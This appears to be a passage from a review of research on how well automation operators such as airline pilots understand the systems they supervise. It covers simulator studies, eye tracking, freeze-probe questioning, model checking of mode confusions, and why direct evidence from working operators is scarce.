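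Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven less routine ones. In one of these, the researchers asked each pilot, just before take-off, how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the automatic throttle pushes the engines to take-off thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the throttle levers back before then without disconnecting the automatic throttle, the levers move forward again.

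| Pilot's answer | Pilots | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Would disconnect the automatic throttle, and knew why | 3 | Understood the system |
| Would disconnect it, but only as standard procedure | 1 | Missing knowledge |
| Left this out at first, but knew how the throttle worked | 3 | Knowledge not applied |
| Left this out and did not know how it worked | 13 | Missing knowledge |

Scoring only the procedure would credit four pilots and scoring only the knowledge would credit six, but only three are in both groups. The other three pilots with the knowledge didn't get the procedure right. Sarter and Woods describe knowledge that people have but don't use when they need it as "inert". The researchers may have prompted these three, though, because they realised their mistake only when asked whether they would also disconnect the throttle.

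Nobody abandoned a take-off. The answers are good direct evidence of what the pilots knew, but a pilot who felt the levers moving forward might still pull them back. Two pilots said they would hold the levers back just in case. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots would do this in a real emergency unless they expected the levers to move.

The other tasks and questions revealed several different kinds of problem.

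| Task or question | Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 of 20 knew the altitude; 8 knew only that it depended on altitude; 3 named the wrong condition; 4 had no idea | Missing knowledge |
| How would you switch off approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams? | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none; 7 mixed ways that work with ways that don't | Missing knowledge |
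| What happens if you command too steep a climb in vertical speed mode? | 11 of 20 could not say that the system changes mode to protect the aircraft's speed | Missing knowledge |
| Start the final descent in approach mode | 8 of 20 didn't select a lower altitude first, and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level | Missing knowledge or a forgotten step |
| Enter a new target and engage a mode that uses it | 7 of 20 forgot to engage a mode at least once, 11 times in all | Mostly lapses of attention |
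| Notice the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the descent | Some pilots took several minutes | Missed information |

The omissions count as lapses because pilots who didn't know they had to engage a mode would presumably have left out the step every time, and the seven who forgot it averaged fewer than two omissions each. The seven included five of the six trainees. Sarter and Woods suggest that the cockpit layout may have contributed, because the keyboard for entering a route is some distance from the buttons that make the aircraft follow it.

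The glideslope failure shows the value of a follow-up question. When the signal failed at about 3,000 feet, the indications disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took minutes to notice the failure even though they were looking straight at the main display. They missed information that the design made easy to miss. Once the pilots knew about the failure, the researchers asked what it would do to the aircraft. Fifty-four per cent answered correctly, but only 15 per cent knew how a failure below 1,500 feet would differ. (These percentages fit a group of 13 better than the full 20.) Many pilots would therefore have been unsure what to expect even if they had noticed the failure immediately.

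The method a pilot chose was a poor guide to what the pilot knew. Early in the flight, air traffic control asked the pilots to fly along a line leading away from a radio beacon. Most of the trainees used the computer, the more sophisticated method, while most of the experienced pilots used the panel. All six trainees had difficulty with the computer method. None of them realised that the computer flies only towards points, so the pilot has to create a point on the line. Treating the use of an advanced feature as a sign of understanding would have wrongly ranked the trainees above the experienced pilots.

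When the pilots later had to make an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, the preferences reversed. Most of the experienced pilots programmed the computer, and most of the trainees used the panel. This time the trainees' choice did match a gap in their knowledge, because five of the six couldn't explain how to program such a descent. The researchers could distinguish a preference from a gap in knowledge only because they asked about the methods the pilots had not chosen.

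Some pilots were surprised by their own answers, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods think that pilots can remain unaware of such gaps for years, because they get by with a few familiar methods and rarely meet situations that would expose the gaps. This is another reason to be cautious about the questionnaire, in which 45 per cent of respondents admitted that they didn't understand some features.

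The study is strong evidence that qualified pilots can operate a system well every day and still have serious gaps in their understanding of it. It does not show how well pilots understand flight management systems overall, because Sarter and Woods chose situations they knew to be difficult, which made high failure rates likely. The questions may also have made pilots think harder than they would on an ordinary flight.

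Sarter and Woods later ran a full simulation of the Airbus A320, which had more advanced automation. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports that pilots still made mode errors and encountered automation surprises. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the system acts more independently and its parts affect each other more.

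A late response could come from missing knowledge, missed information or a lapse of attention, and the two researchers' term, "mode awareness", doesn't distinguish between these causes. They define a lack of it as a lack of knowledge and understanding of the automation's current and future status and behaviour. This covers both a pilot who doesn't know which mode is active and one who knows the mode but not what it will do. The first pilot needs a better display or better habits of checking it, and the second needs to learn something about the system.

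### Recording where pilots look

Eye tracking can help distinguish these two pilots because it records whether each looked at the mode display. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used it with ten captains and ten first officers who regularly flew the Boeing 747-400. The pilots made a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, during which several events tested how well they monitored the automation. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements, and tested their knowledge of the automation after the flight.

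The pilots looked at basic flight information far more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that the mode they had selected was in use or to notice when the system changed mode by itself. These results mainly show missed information, but in other cases the pilots took in the name of the mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft. That could be a lapse of attention or missing knowledge. The researchers concluded that gaps in understanding were part of the explanation, along with displays that made the system's behaviour hard to see.

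Combining the measures is more informative than using any one of them. For example, if several operators at the tank fail to move the valve after the controller switches to manual, their eye movements would suggest one explanation and their answers to a later question about manual mode would suggest another.

| | Later answers correctly | Later answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Never looked at the label** | Missed information | Missed information and missing knowledge |
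| **Looked at the label** | Lapse of attention, or another task seemed more urgent | Missing knowledge |

Missing knowledge may be why an operator in the top right cell never looked, so teaching them to check the screen more often might not help much.

The researcher also has to ask the question at the right time. Asking it before the simulation will probably make operators pay more attention to the mode, but afterwards some may have learned the answer from watching the tank overflow.

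Eye tracking measures awareness less precisely than the table suggests. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 study as evidence that people can look directly at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it. The glideslope failure in the earlier study seems to be another example. People can also be aware of something they never looked at directly, perhaps because a colleague mentioned it. The paper recommends adding other measures, such as what operators report and how they use the controls.

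### Freezing the simulation to ask questions

Researchers can also find out what operators have noticed by stopping the simulation and asking them. The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, developed by the engineer Mica Endsley. The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the operators can't predict, blanks the screens, and asks a set of short questions before resuming. The computer records the true state of the system at that moment, so the researcher can mark most of the answers objectively.

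The questions follow Endsley's account of situation awareness, which Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, sets out as three levels. At the tank, the researcher might ask:

- Level 1, perception: "What mode is the controller in?"
- Level 2, comprehension: "Is anything correcting the level at the moment?"
- Level 3, projection: "Where will the level be in five minutes?"

The first question tests little more than what the operator has noticed and remembered. The other two also require a mental model, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the operator lacked an accurate model or knowledge of the present state. One operator may wrongly expect the controller to bring the level down because they believe it is still in automatic mode. Another may know that it is in manual mode but make the same wrong forecast because they think manual mode corrects large drifts.

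Averages have the same problem when a correct forecast requires knowing both the current mode and what each mode does. If 80 per cent of operators know the first, 70 per cent know the second, and the two are unrelated, 56 per cent know both. Someone who saw only that 56 per cent made a correct forecast couldn't tell whether to improve the display or the training.

A researcher can partly get around this by looking only at the forecasts of operators who named the right mode. It is simpler to tell every operator that the controller is in manual mode and then ask what the valve will do, but that is a prediction test, which doesn't require freezing the simulator. Sarter and Woods asked many of their questions this way, with the flight continuing and the displays in view. Blanking the screens tests what operators have noticed and can remember, so a question about how the system works is a fairer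 test of lasting knowledge when the screens stay on.

Freezing the simulator to question operators lets researchers catch a misunderstanding before it affects anything, instead of waiting to see what operators do. But a question about the mode may lead operators to check it more often for the rest of the session.

Investigators can also use Endsley's levels to classify mistakes after real incidents. Gawron describes a 1996 analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported to a US aviation safety database. They classified lacking a mental model and using the wrong one separately from failing to monitor. Failure to monitor was the largest problem, most often because of distraction by another task.

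This suggests that failing to notice information causes more trouble in aviation than gaps in knowledge do, but the comparison may be unfair. Pilots who were distracted usually realize it later and can report it, whereas pilots who don't know about a feature of the automation may still not know about it when they write their report. An analyst who has only the report could easily mistake a gap in understanding for poor monitoring.

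### Nuclear operators in realistic simulators

To infer understanding from performance, researchers need a reasonably good account of what else affects performance. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have spent about twenty years studying how people work with automation in realistic process-control simulators, doubt that human factors research has such an account. They write in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the field's models have been of little use for predicting how operators in these studies would perform.

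Jamieson and Skraaning mainly criticize the idea of levels of automation, which ranks systems by how much of the work the machine does. Researchers have used these levels to predict that more automation will improve routine performance and reduce workload, but worsen people's situation awareness and make them less able to take over after a failure. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and colleagues broadly supported these predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies used participants who weren't students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

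The paper that discusses these four studies also reports its own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator. The experiment compared four levels of automation for carrying out procedures. More automation made no significant difference to routine performance or workload. It was associated with better situation awareness, contrary to the usual prediction, and the effect was large.

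The operators evidently knew more about the state of the plant at some levels of automation than at others, but this made no detectable difference to how well they did the task. A researcher who measured only performance would have had no reason to think that the operators' situation awareness had changed. Performance scores could miss a gap in a mental model in the same way.

The comparison with the other studies is less convincing. It uses rank correlations between the level of automation and the outcome, and counts differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. A study that finds no significant differences therefore gets a correlation of zero, even if it had too few participants to detect a real effect. Studies of professional operators tend to be small, so we should expect some zeros. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about this ranking method, which they took from the meta-analysis.

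Their argument is also about predicting performance from the design of the automation, not about measuring mental models, so it doesn't show that tests of operators' understanding fail. But it does make it risky to infer a particular misunderstanding from a poor result in a complex scenario, because many other things can affect the result.

### Surprises that don't come from a gap in understanding

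In 2023, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures, and several researchers responded in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The classification distinguishes broken components, parts that work individually but interact badly, and breakdowns between people and automation. It puts human and organisational slips and misconceptions in a separate category. Much of the exchange concerns what should count as a failure, but some of it is directly relevant to when a researcher can attribute a surprise to an operator's mental model.

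Operators can't always see the information that the automation acts on. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) uses as its main example MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it detects a possible stall. The original version acted when the flaps were fully retracted, the autopilot was off, and a sensor reported that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high. On two flights that ended in fatal crashes, a faulty sensor reported a high angle from the start, but the pilots' instruments didn't show that angle.

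A pilot who knew all three conditions could have checked the flaps and the autopilot, but not the sensor reading. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person who could see the reading would probably have concluded that the sensor was faulty, because the aircraft was climbing normally. In a simulator, a pilot who knew the rule and one who had never heard of MCAS might be equally surprised when the nose went down. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to give both pilots the sensor reading and ask what the system would do.

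Even when an operator has the wrong mental model, the cause may lie outside the operator. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, objects to treating such mistakes as separate from the automation. A misleading product name can encourage them, as can training that doesn't match the system or can't keep up with software updates. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, similarly argues that when operators seem to have had too little training, their unfamiliarity with a system may come from an interface that makes it hard to learn on the job. A simulator study that finds a gap in operators' understanding doesn't by itself show whether to change the training or the display. To find out, the researcher could compare operators who had the same training but use different displays.

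Chiou also writes that researchers infer abstract concepts such as trust from things they can observe, often incompletely, and that different researchers choose different things to observe. The same is true of mental models. One simulator study may count a slow response as a sign of poor understanding, while another counts a wrong answer, so the two studies can produce different assessments of the same operator.

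In a 2021 experiment that Cooke describes, teams of three controlled a simulated drone that took reconnaissance photographs. One member, secretly working for the researchers, played an artificial teammate that sometimes misunderstood instructions. When a display failed, the other two members passed each other the missing information. When the artificial teammate failed, only teams that kept repeating their request succeeded, and many gave up and moved on to the next target. Some participants said they must have been at fault, because they were new to the task and the AI ought to know better. From their actions alone, a researcher might have concluded that they knew the AI was wrong and had decided not to waste time arguing with it.

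## Operator models written as state machines

Before running a simulator study, researchers have to guess which misunderstandings are worth building a scenario around. If they describe the automation and a suspected misunderstanding precisely enough, a computer can search for situations where the misunderstanding would matter.

Researchers usually write operator models as state machines. A state machine lists the states a system can be in and what each event does in each state. The tank controller has two states, automatic and manual. If the sensor signal fails, the controller switches from automatic to manual. When the signal returns, it stays in manual until the operator selects automatic again.

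An operator's beliefs about the controller can also be written as a state machine. Suppose an operator thinks that automatic mode resumes by itself when the signal returns. The operator's machine then differs from the controller's in one rule. Both go to manual when the signal fails, but when it returns, the controller stays in manual and the operator's machine goes to automatic. The operator will therefore leave the valve alone when it needs adjusting. This disagreement is easy to find by hand, but an aircraft autopilot has far more combinations of modes and events.

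### Rushby's autopilot example

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, uses a model checker to automate the comparison. A model checker is a program that checks every state a system can reach and reports any that break a stated condition. His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators.

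One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain entered the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that makes the autopilot stop the climb at the chosen altitude. At 4,000 feet the captain changed the mode that controlled the climb. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to start levelling off. The autopilot switched to a level-off mode and disarmed capture, since the new mode would now stop the climb. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to adjust the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of level-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

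Rushby's version leaves out speeds and exact altitudes and keeps only the modes and the events that change them. He then adds a simple mental model that a pilot might plausibly have.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the supposed mental model contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if it is already armed | The same |
| Pilot selects a climb mode | Changes how the aircraft climbs | The same, with no effect on where the climb stops |
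| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, enters level-off mode and disarms capture | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | Holds that altitude | Capture has finished |

The real autopilot will stop the climb if capture is armed or if it is already in level-off mode. The two machines therefore agree as long as

$$\text{pilot expects a stop} \iff (\text{capture is armed}) \ \text{or} \ (\text{mode} = \text{level-off}).$$

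The model checker, Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), starts from the initial state and tries every event. It records each new state it reaches and tries every event from that state too. It stops when it finds a state that breaks the condition or when there are no new states left to try. Here it found the following sequence in 0.24 seconds.

| Step | Mode | Capture armed? | Will the climb stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
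|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb mode | Climb | No | **No** | **Yes** |

This is what happened to the captain. The pilot's belief about the mechanism is already wrong in the third row, but this does no harm until the pilot touches the controls again.

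Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same incident by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude. Rushby made that change and ran the search again. This time Murφ found that selecting altitude hold during the climb now disarmed capture, though the pilot would still expect it to be armed. After he corrected that, Murφ found that if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time after level-off had begun, the pilot would think capture was off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button in level-off mode, and Murφ found no more disagreements.

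Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief about whether capture is on. This pilot knows the rules but misremembers the current state, which is a failure of situation awareness. He then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light and the repaired autopilot, the pilot's belief was always correct after an action.

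A search like this covers much more than a simulator study, in which test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Test pilots do, however, behave more like real pilots than a few rules do, and the search result applies only to the simplified description. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe formal verification as proving things about "an appropriately scaled model of a system". Rushby says he has no idea whether his rules match the real autopilot. His final result also covers only one supposed mental model, so a pilot with different beliefs could still be surprised by the repaired design.

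### Where the supposed mental model comes from

Rushby wanted to find designs that make errors more likely, and he argues that testing beliefs suggested by training materials or human factors specialists is enough for this. He did not question any pilots, so the search shows where a particular belief would fail, but not whether any operator holds it.

The captain's remark fits the supposed mental model quite well. Someone who believes that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its chosen altitude would conclude, when the aircraft flew past, that capture had never armed. But a captain who understood level-off mode perfectly could have made the same mistake, because nobody can read a display change in a tenth of a second. That captain might also have said "it didn't arm" as a quick guess. To find out what the captain believed, someone would have had to ask the captain what happens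 to capture when the aircraft nears its chosen altitude.

A manual is one obvious source for a supposed mental model, and Rushby suggests writing the manual itself as a state machine and checking it against the system. This seems worthwhile because Denis Javaux, a psychologist who studied the Boeing 737 autopilot at the Belgian airline Sabena, found the operations manual sometimes incomplete, inconsistent or wrong. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) listed 44 rules for when four of the autopilot's modes arm, engage or disengage. He needed a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions to finish the list.

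Javaux also proposed a theory of how pilots' knowledge comes to differ from such rules, based on how often a rule applies and how often each of its conditions is met. Pilots have only a weak memory of rules that rarely apply, and may not know them at all. They remember the rules they use often, but forget a condition that is nearly always met. For example, pressing the altitude-hold switch makes the aircraft hold its current altitude unless it is following the glideslope. Pilots seldom want to hold altitude while following the glideslope, so many forget this exception and press the switch repeatedly when it doesn't work.

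This gets worse because people also look for patterns across rules, and tend to extend them to cases they don't fit. In three of the 737's modes, the autopilot levels off by itself as the aircraft approaches its chosen altitude. In go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing, it does so only under extra conditions. One is that the chosen altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the mode engaged. If it wasn't, the aircraft keeps climbing. Go-arounds are rare, this condition is usually met, and the mode resembles the other three, so pilots have several reasons to expect the autopilot to level off by itself in this mode too.

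The theory is plausible, and it could explain why so many of Sarter and Woods's pilots gave the wrong procedure for abandoning a take-off at 40 knots. Javaux notes that pilots usually practise abandoning take-offs at high speed, when pulling back the throttle levers is enough. But he developed the theory partly to explain Sarter and Woods's results, so those results can't independently test it. Sabena's instructors confirmed some difficulties that the theory predicted and that nobody had reported to him before, which is better evidence. However, he estimated how often the rules applied by interviewing instructors, some of whom rarely flew on normal services, and he had not yet run his planned experiments.

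Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, combined the theory with model checking. Their example was a surprise that had occurred several times on the Airbus A320. A pilot descending to land sets the chosen altitude above the aircraft in case of a go-around, then extends the flaps too early. This lowers the maximum permitted speed, so the aircraft is now flying too fast. The speed protection switches to a mode that heads for the chosen altitude, and the aircraft starts to climb.

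Pilots rarely see that mode change, so Crow and colleagues left it out of the assumed mental model. Murφ then reported that the model and the autopilot disagreed. This is somewhat circular, because a search will always find a missing rule if the system can reach a state where the rule matters. The search is more useful for showing how the aircraft reaches that state, in this case through the ordinary action of extending the flaps. The exercise also reconstructed a known problem, which is easier than predicting a new one.

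Javaux asked seven Airbus instructors and test pilots to rate how important it was for Airbus A340 pilots to know each condition in 268 mode changes. He wanted to find the simplest mental model with which a pilot could safely fly the aircraft. One condition for engaging both autopilots, that the aircraft is banked less than 40 degrees, scored an average of 1.5 out of 4, so he left it out. The experts agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. Their ratings concern what pilots need to know, and a model checker could test whether ignoring a condition is safe, but neither method would measure what pilots actually know.

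### When a correct mental model isn't enough

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method that also compares a machine with a user's model of it but puts more emphasis on the display. It checks whether the display and the training material give people enough information to do a particular task. According to Rushby, they describe an autopilot then in use that could make it impossible for pilots to predict the consequences of certain actions.

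Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give a simpler example. Degani was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal on the exit ramp, expecting the car to keep slowing down. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car sped into the intersection, which was empty.

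The state machine for this car has one state in which the cruise control is on with no set speed, and another in which the driver is using the accelerator to override a set speed of 40. If the driver releases the pedal, the car keeps slowing down in the first state, but in the second it slows to 40 and holds that speed. The controls look the same in both states, so a driver who knew every rule of the system but had forgotten setting a speed ten miles earlier could not have predicted which would happen.

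Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, state this as a general rule. The operator can distinguish two states of the whole system only if $s_h$, all the information available to the operator at a given moment, differs between them. If $s_h$ is the same in both but the system will respond differently, training on the rules cannot help the operator predict the response.

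Rushby's basic search finds false rules in the mental model of a pilot who is assumed to keep track of every event, whereas Degani's analysis also finds problems for people whose rules are correct. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, which describes an aviation research project, Mauro likewise distinguishes inadequate mental models from inadequate information about the automation's state, and argues that no single remedy can address both.

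### How much behaviour can reveal

Researchers use model checking to find where a given operator belief would cause trouble. They often want to do the reverse and infer an operator's beliefs from the operator's actions. Even under ideal conditions, those actions can be consistent with many different beliefs.

Suppose the tank's valve opens further by itself only if the operator has selected automatic mode, the sensor signal is present, the level is above its target, and the valve's motor has power. Each condition is either met or not, so there are $2^4 = 16$ situations. Suppose also that a researcher can always tell from the operator's actions whether the operator expects the valve to open. This is optimistic, since operators miss things and make slips.

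A yes-or-no model of the valve gives one expectation for each of the 16 situations, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible models. Observing the operator in a new situation rules out half of the remaining models. After 12 situations, $2^{16-12} = 2^4 = 16$ models still fit everything the operator has done.

Suppose the operator's expectations were correct in all 12 situations, and the other four are those in which the signal is missing and the level is above its target. The table shows what three of the 16 remaining models predict in those four situations.

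| Automatic selected? | Motor has power? | Correct model | Model that ignores the signal | Model in which losing the signal at a high level opens the valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stays put | **Opens** | **Opens** |
| Yes | No | Stays put | Stays put | Stays put |
| No | Yes | Stays put | Stays put | **Opens** |
| No | No | Stays put | Stays put | Stays put |

More observations of the operator in the first 12 situations would not distinguish these models. An observation in the first row would distinguish the correct model from the other two, and one in the third row would distinguish those two from each other. To rule out all but one of the 16 models, the researcher would need to observe the operator in all four rows.

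Assumptions about how people think can reduce the number of possible models. The researcher might assume the operator believes that meeting a condition either helps the valve to open or makes no difference. The operator doesn't expect the valve to open when the signal is present but the power is off, so under this assumption they won't expect it to open when the signal is also missing. The same reasoning applies when automatic mode isn't selected. This settles the last three rows and leaves two models, the correct one and the one that ignores the signal. One observation in the first row would then distinguish them.

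But this assumption also rules out the model in the last column, which a sensible operator could hold because engineers design some valves to open when they lose their signal. A researcher who also chooses the model with the fewest conditions will conclude that the operator ignores the signal. Javaux's theory supports the same conclusion, since the signal is nearly always present. A researcher who instead assumes that operators believe what they were taught in training will choose the correct model. The 12 observations support both models equally well, but the tank overflows under only one of them.

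The problem grows quickly with the size of the system. A fifth condition would make 32 situations and more than four billion possible models. Real automation also has memory, as the cruise control did, so an operator's expectation may depend on the order of earlier events as well as present conditions. Prediction tests have the same weakness if they cover too few cases.

A model checker could help here if the researcher gave it two possible mental models instead of a mental model and a machine. The sequence it found would end in a situation where the two models lead to different expectations. The researcher could then stage that situation in a simulator or describe it in a prediction test.

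### Testing predicted conflicts on pilots

In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tested formal predictions on people. They assumed that pilots know the autopilot's rules but may miss a change that it makes by itself. They avoided Rushby's method because it requires assumptions about what pilots wrongly believe.

Pizziol and colleagues used a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur. One token marks the autopilot's actual state and another marks the state the pilot is aware of. If the autopilot changes state without the pilot noticing, only the first token moves. Some later events require both tokens to be in matching places, so those events can no longer happen, which appears in the analysis as a deadlock. The researchers found three state changes that would cause a deadlock in an autopilot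 they had designed, then staged all three for ten general aviation pilots in a moving flight simulator.

| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced the conflict | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed when it should have levelled off, to avoid excessive speed | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief period of excessive speed | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when it should have descended | 9 | 8 | 1 |

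The analysis found changes that cause real trouble. It treated all three as the same kind of problem, but the pilots' results on them were very different. The first conflict came during a busy climb, when pilots said they were concentrating on entering instructions. The second came as the aircraft approached its chosen altitude, when they were watching the altimeter anyway. Every pilot faced the conflicts in the same order, so practice and workload may also have affected the results.

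The test was also easy to pass. Pizziol and colleagues counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some pilots failed to resolve a conflict. They reported no comparison with automatic changes that the analysis had classed as harmless, so the experiment can't show how well the method separates dangerous changes from safe ones.

It is even harder to draw conclusions about the pilots' mental models. Before the test, each pilot had a tutorial on the autopilot and had to explain its logic correctly at least twice. They then trained in the simulator for an hour, where they practised recovering from all three situations. Yet after the third conflict, only one pilot said he had understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others said it had failed. They had recently explained the rule that produced this behaviour, so they seem to have known it but not used it, like some of Sarter and Woods's pilots.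 Someone who inferred their mental models from the flight alone could easily have concluded that they had never learned the rule.

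## Why direct evidence from operators has been scarce

Pizziol and colleagues knew that their pilots had learned the autopilot's rules because each pilot had explained them before the flight. Studies of professional operators often include no such explanations, leaving researchers with only the operators' behaviour to go on. Possible reasons include the vagueness of the idea of a mental model and the cost of taking a pilot off duty, and the evidence supports some reasons much better than others.

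### How much evidence there is

In February 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council held a two-day workshop where nine experts, including Rasmussen, Rouse and Woods, discussed how to study people who supervise automatic systems. In the workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) call finding out what an operator's mental model is "a major research problem".

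The experts list plenty of existing techniques: debriefings, recollections of critical incidents, thinking aloud, replays of video recordings, and several formal methods that turn a person's judgements into numbers. They object that most of the formal methods collect information in a very specific form, which may leave out the part of an operator's understanding that conflicts with the system's design. For instance, a researcher could measure exactly how much weight a tank operator gives to each alarm and still not know what the operator thinks the valve does in manual mode.

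In 1985, Rouse and Morris complained that researchers were publishing conjectures about mental models much faster than they could test them. The question of method was still open in 2020, when Schrills and Franke wrote in *How to Answer Why* that a key question for AI research was how to survey users' mental models validly.

Researchers have nevertheless questioned many users. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of work on AI that explains itself, refers to a considerable amount of research on users' mental models, typically based on structured interviews or on questions asked during a task. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, reviewed 48 studies of chatbots, voice assistants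 and similar systems, some of which may also be among the 88.

These totals don't separate operators from lay users or students, but the systems studied give some idea of who took part. Very few of the many people who use chatbots and voice assistants supervise one as a job. The 88 studies also include research on self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles, where the participants are presumably mostly drivers.

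Studies in which working operators are questioned are much smaller. Sarter and Woods questioned 20 airline pilots during simulated flights, and Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested another 20 after theirs. Lin and colleagues tested 46 data-centre operators, and the petrochemical field study involved eight operators, bringing the total to 94 people. The data-centre test covered which symptoms of a fault go together, not what any automation would do, and 40 of the other 48 people were pilots of two types of Boeing airliner. Other studies of this kind exist, but a reader could learn almost nothing from these four about what railway signallers or power-station staff understand about their automation.

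A good explanation for the scarcity therefore has to show why researchers seem to have studied so many more users than operators. Difficulties that arise in measuring anyone's mental models can't explain this by themselves.

### Problems that affect every study

One common explanation is that researchers don't agree on what a mental model is. Rouse and Morris blamed much of the confusion on separate fields each adopting the idea and developing their own terms and methods. Forty years later, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy still found the concept fragmented. They report that the type of system and the customs of a research community influence the choice of method more than theory does. In their workshop proposal, Sanchez and colleagues add that researchers often use "mental model" interchangeably with terms such as "folk theory", an informal belief about how something works. They plan to discuss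 whether anyone can meaningfully compare results from different studies.

The loose definition of "mental model" doesn't explain why there is so little evidence from operators. The definition is just as loose for chatbots, and researchers have published dozens of chatbot studies. It does make studies hard to combine. If one researcher scores operators' sketches and another scores their predictions, averaging the two sets of results makes little sense. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by saying exactly what a study tests, such as whether operators know what a valve does in manual mode.

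Another explanation is that nobody has a complete reference model. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that engineers never fully understand a real industrial process. Even the designer's model may not match the finished system, because its parts can interact in ways the designer didn't anticipate. If so, nobody can list everything a perfect operator would know, and researchers can't calculate a percentage for the completeness of an operator's whole mental model, even with more funding.

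The lack of a complete account of a system affects fewer questions than one might expect, though. Sarter and Woods didn't need one for the Boeing 737-300 to know what its automatic throttle does below 64 knots. An engineer can disconnect a tank's sensor and watch what the valve does. Researchers can similarly run a learning system on test cases, as long as the system doesn't change before the participants answer.

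The lack of a reference model is also a poor explanation for why there is less evidence from operators than from users, because the lack is worst for AI systems, which researchers have studied extensively. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that some studies evaluate a specific system, while others explore people's theories about a whole class of systems. The second kind doesn't need a reference model, since a researcher can ask what people believe about chatbots in general without judging whether their answers are correct. Such a study wouldn't help a plant manager who needs to know whether operators correctly understand a particular valve.

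Rouse and Morris suggested that measuring a mental model might change it. They compared the problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which the more precisely one measures a particle's position, the less certain its momentum becomes. In their analogy, position corresponds to what a mental model is now, and momentum to how it is changing. A long interview about manual mode might reveal exactly what an operator believes, but it would also make the operator think about manual mode, which could change those beliefs. A quick test would disturb the beliefs less but also reveal less about them.

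Rouse and Morris call this idea "totally a conjecture", and the analogy with physics is loose. In physics the minimum uncertainty has a known value, but they could not say what the equivalent would be for mental models and suspected that it would differ between kinds of task. There is good evidence, though, for the weaker claim that questions can influence later answers. When Evans and colleagues compared three elicitation methods, the order of the tasks affected the results. Some of Sarter and Woods's pilots realised their mistake about abandoning a take-off only when a question drew their attention to the automatic throttle.

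Questioning an operator can affect that person's later answers, which limits what a researcher can learn about how one operator's mental model changes over time. This is less of a problem when studying a group, because the researcher can test half of the operators in January and the other half in June. The same limit applies equally to studies of chatbot users.

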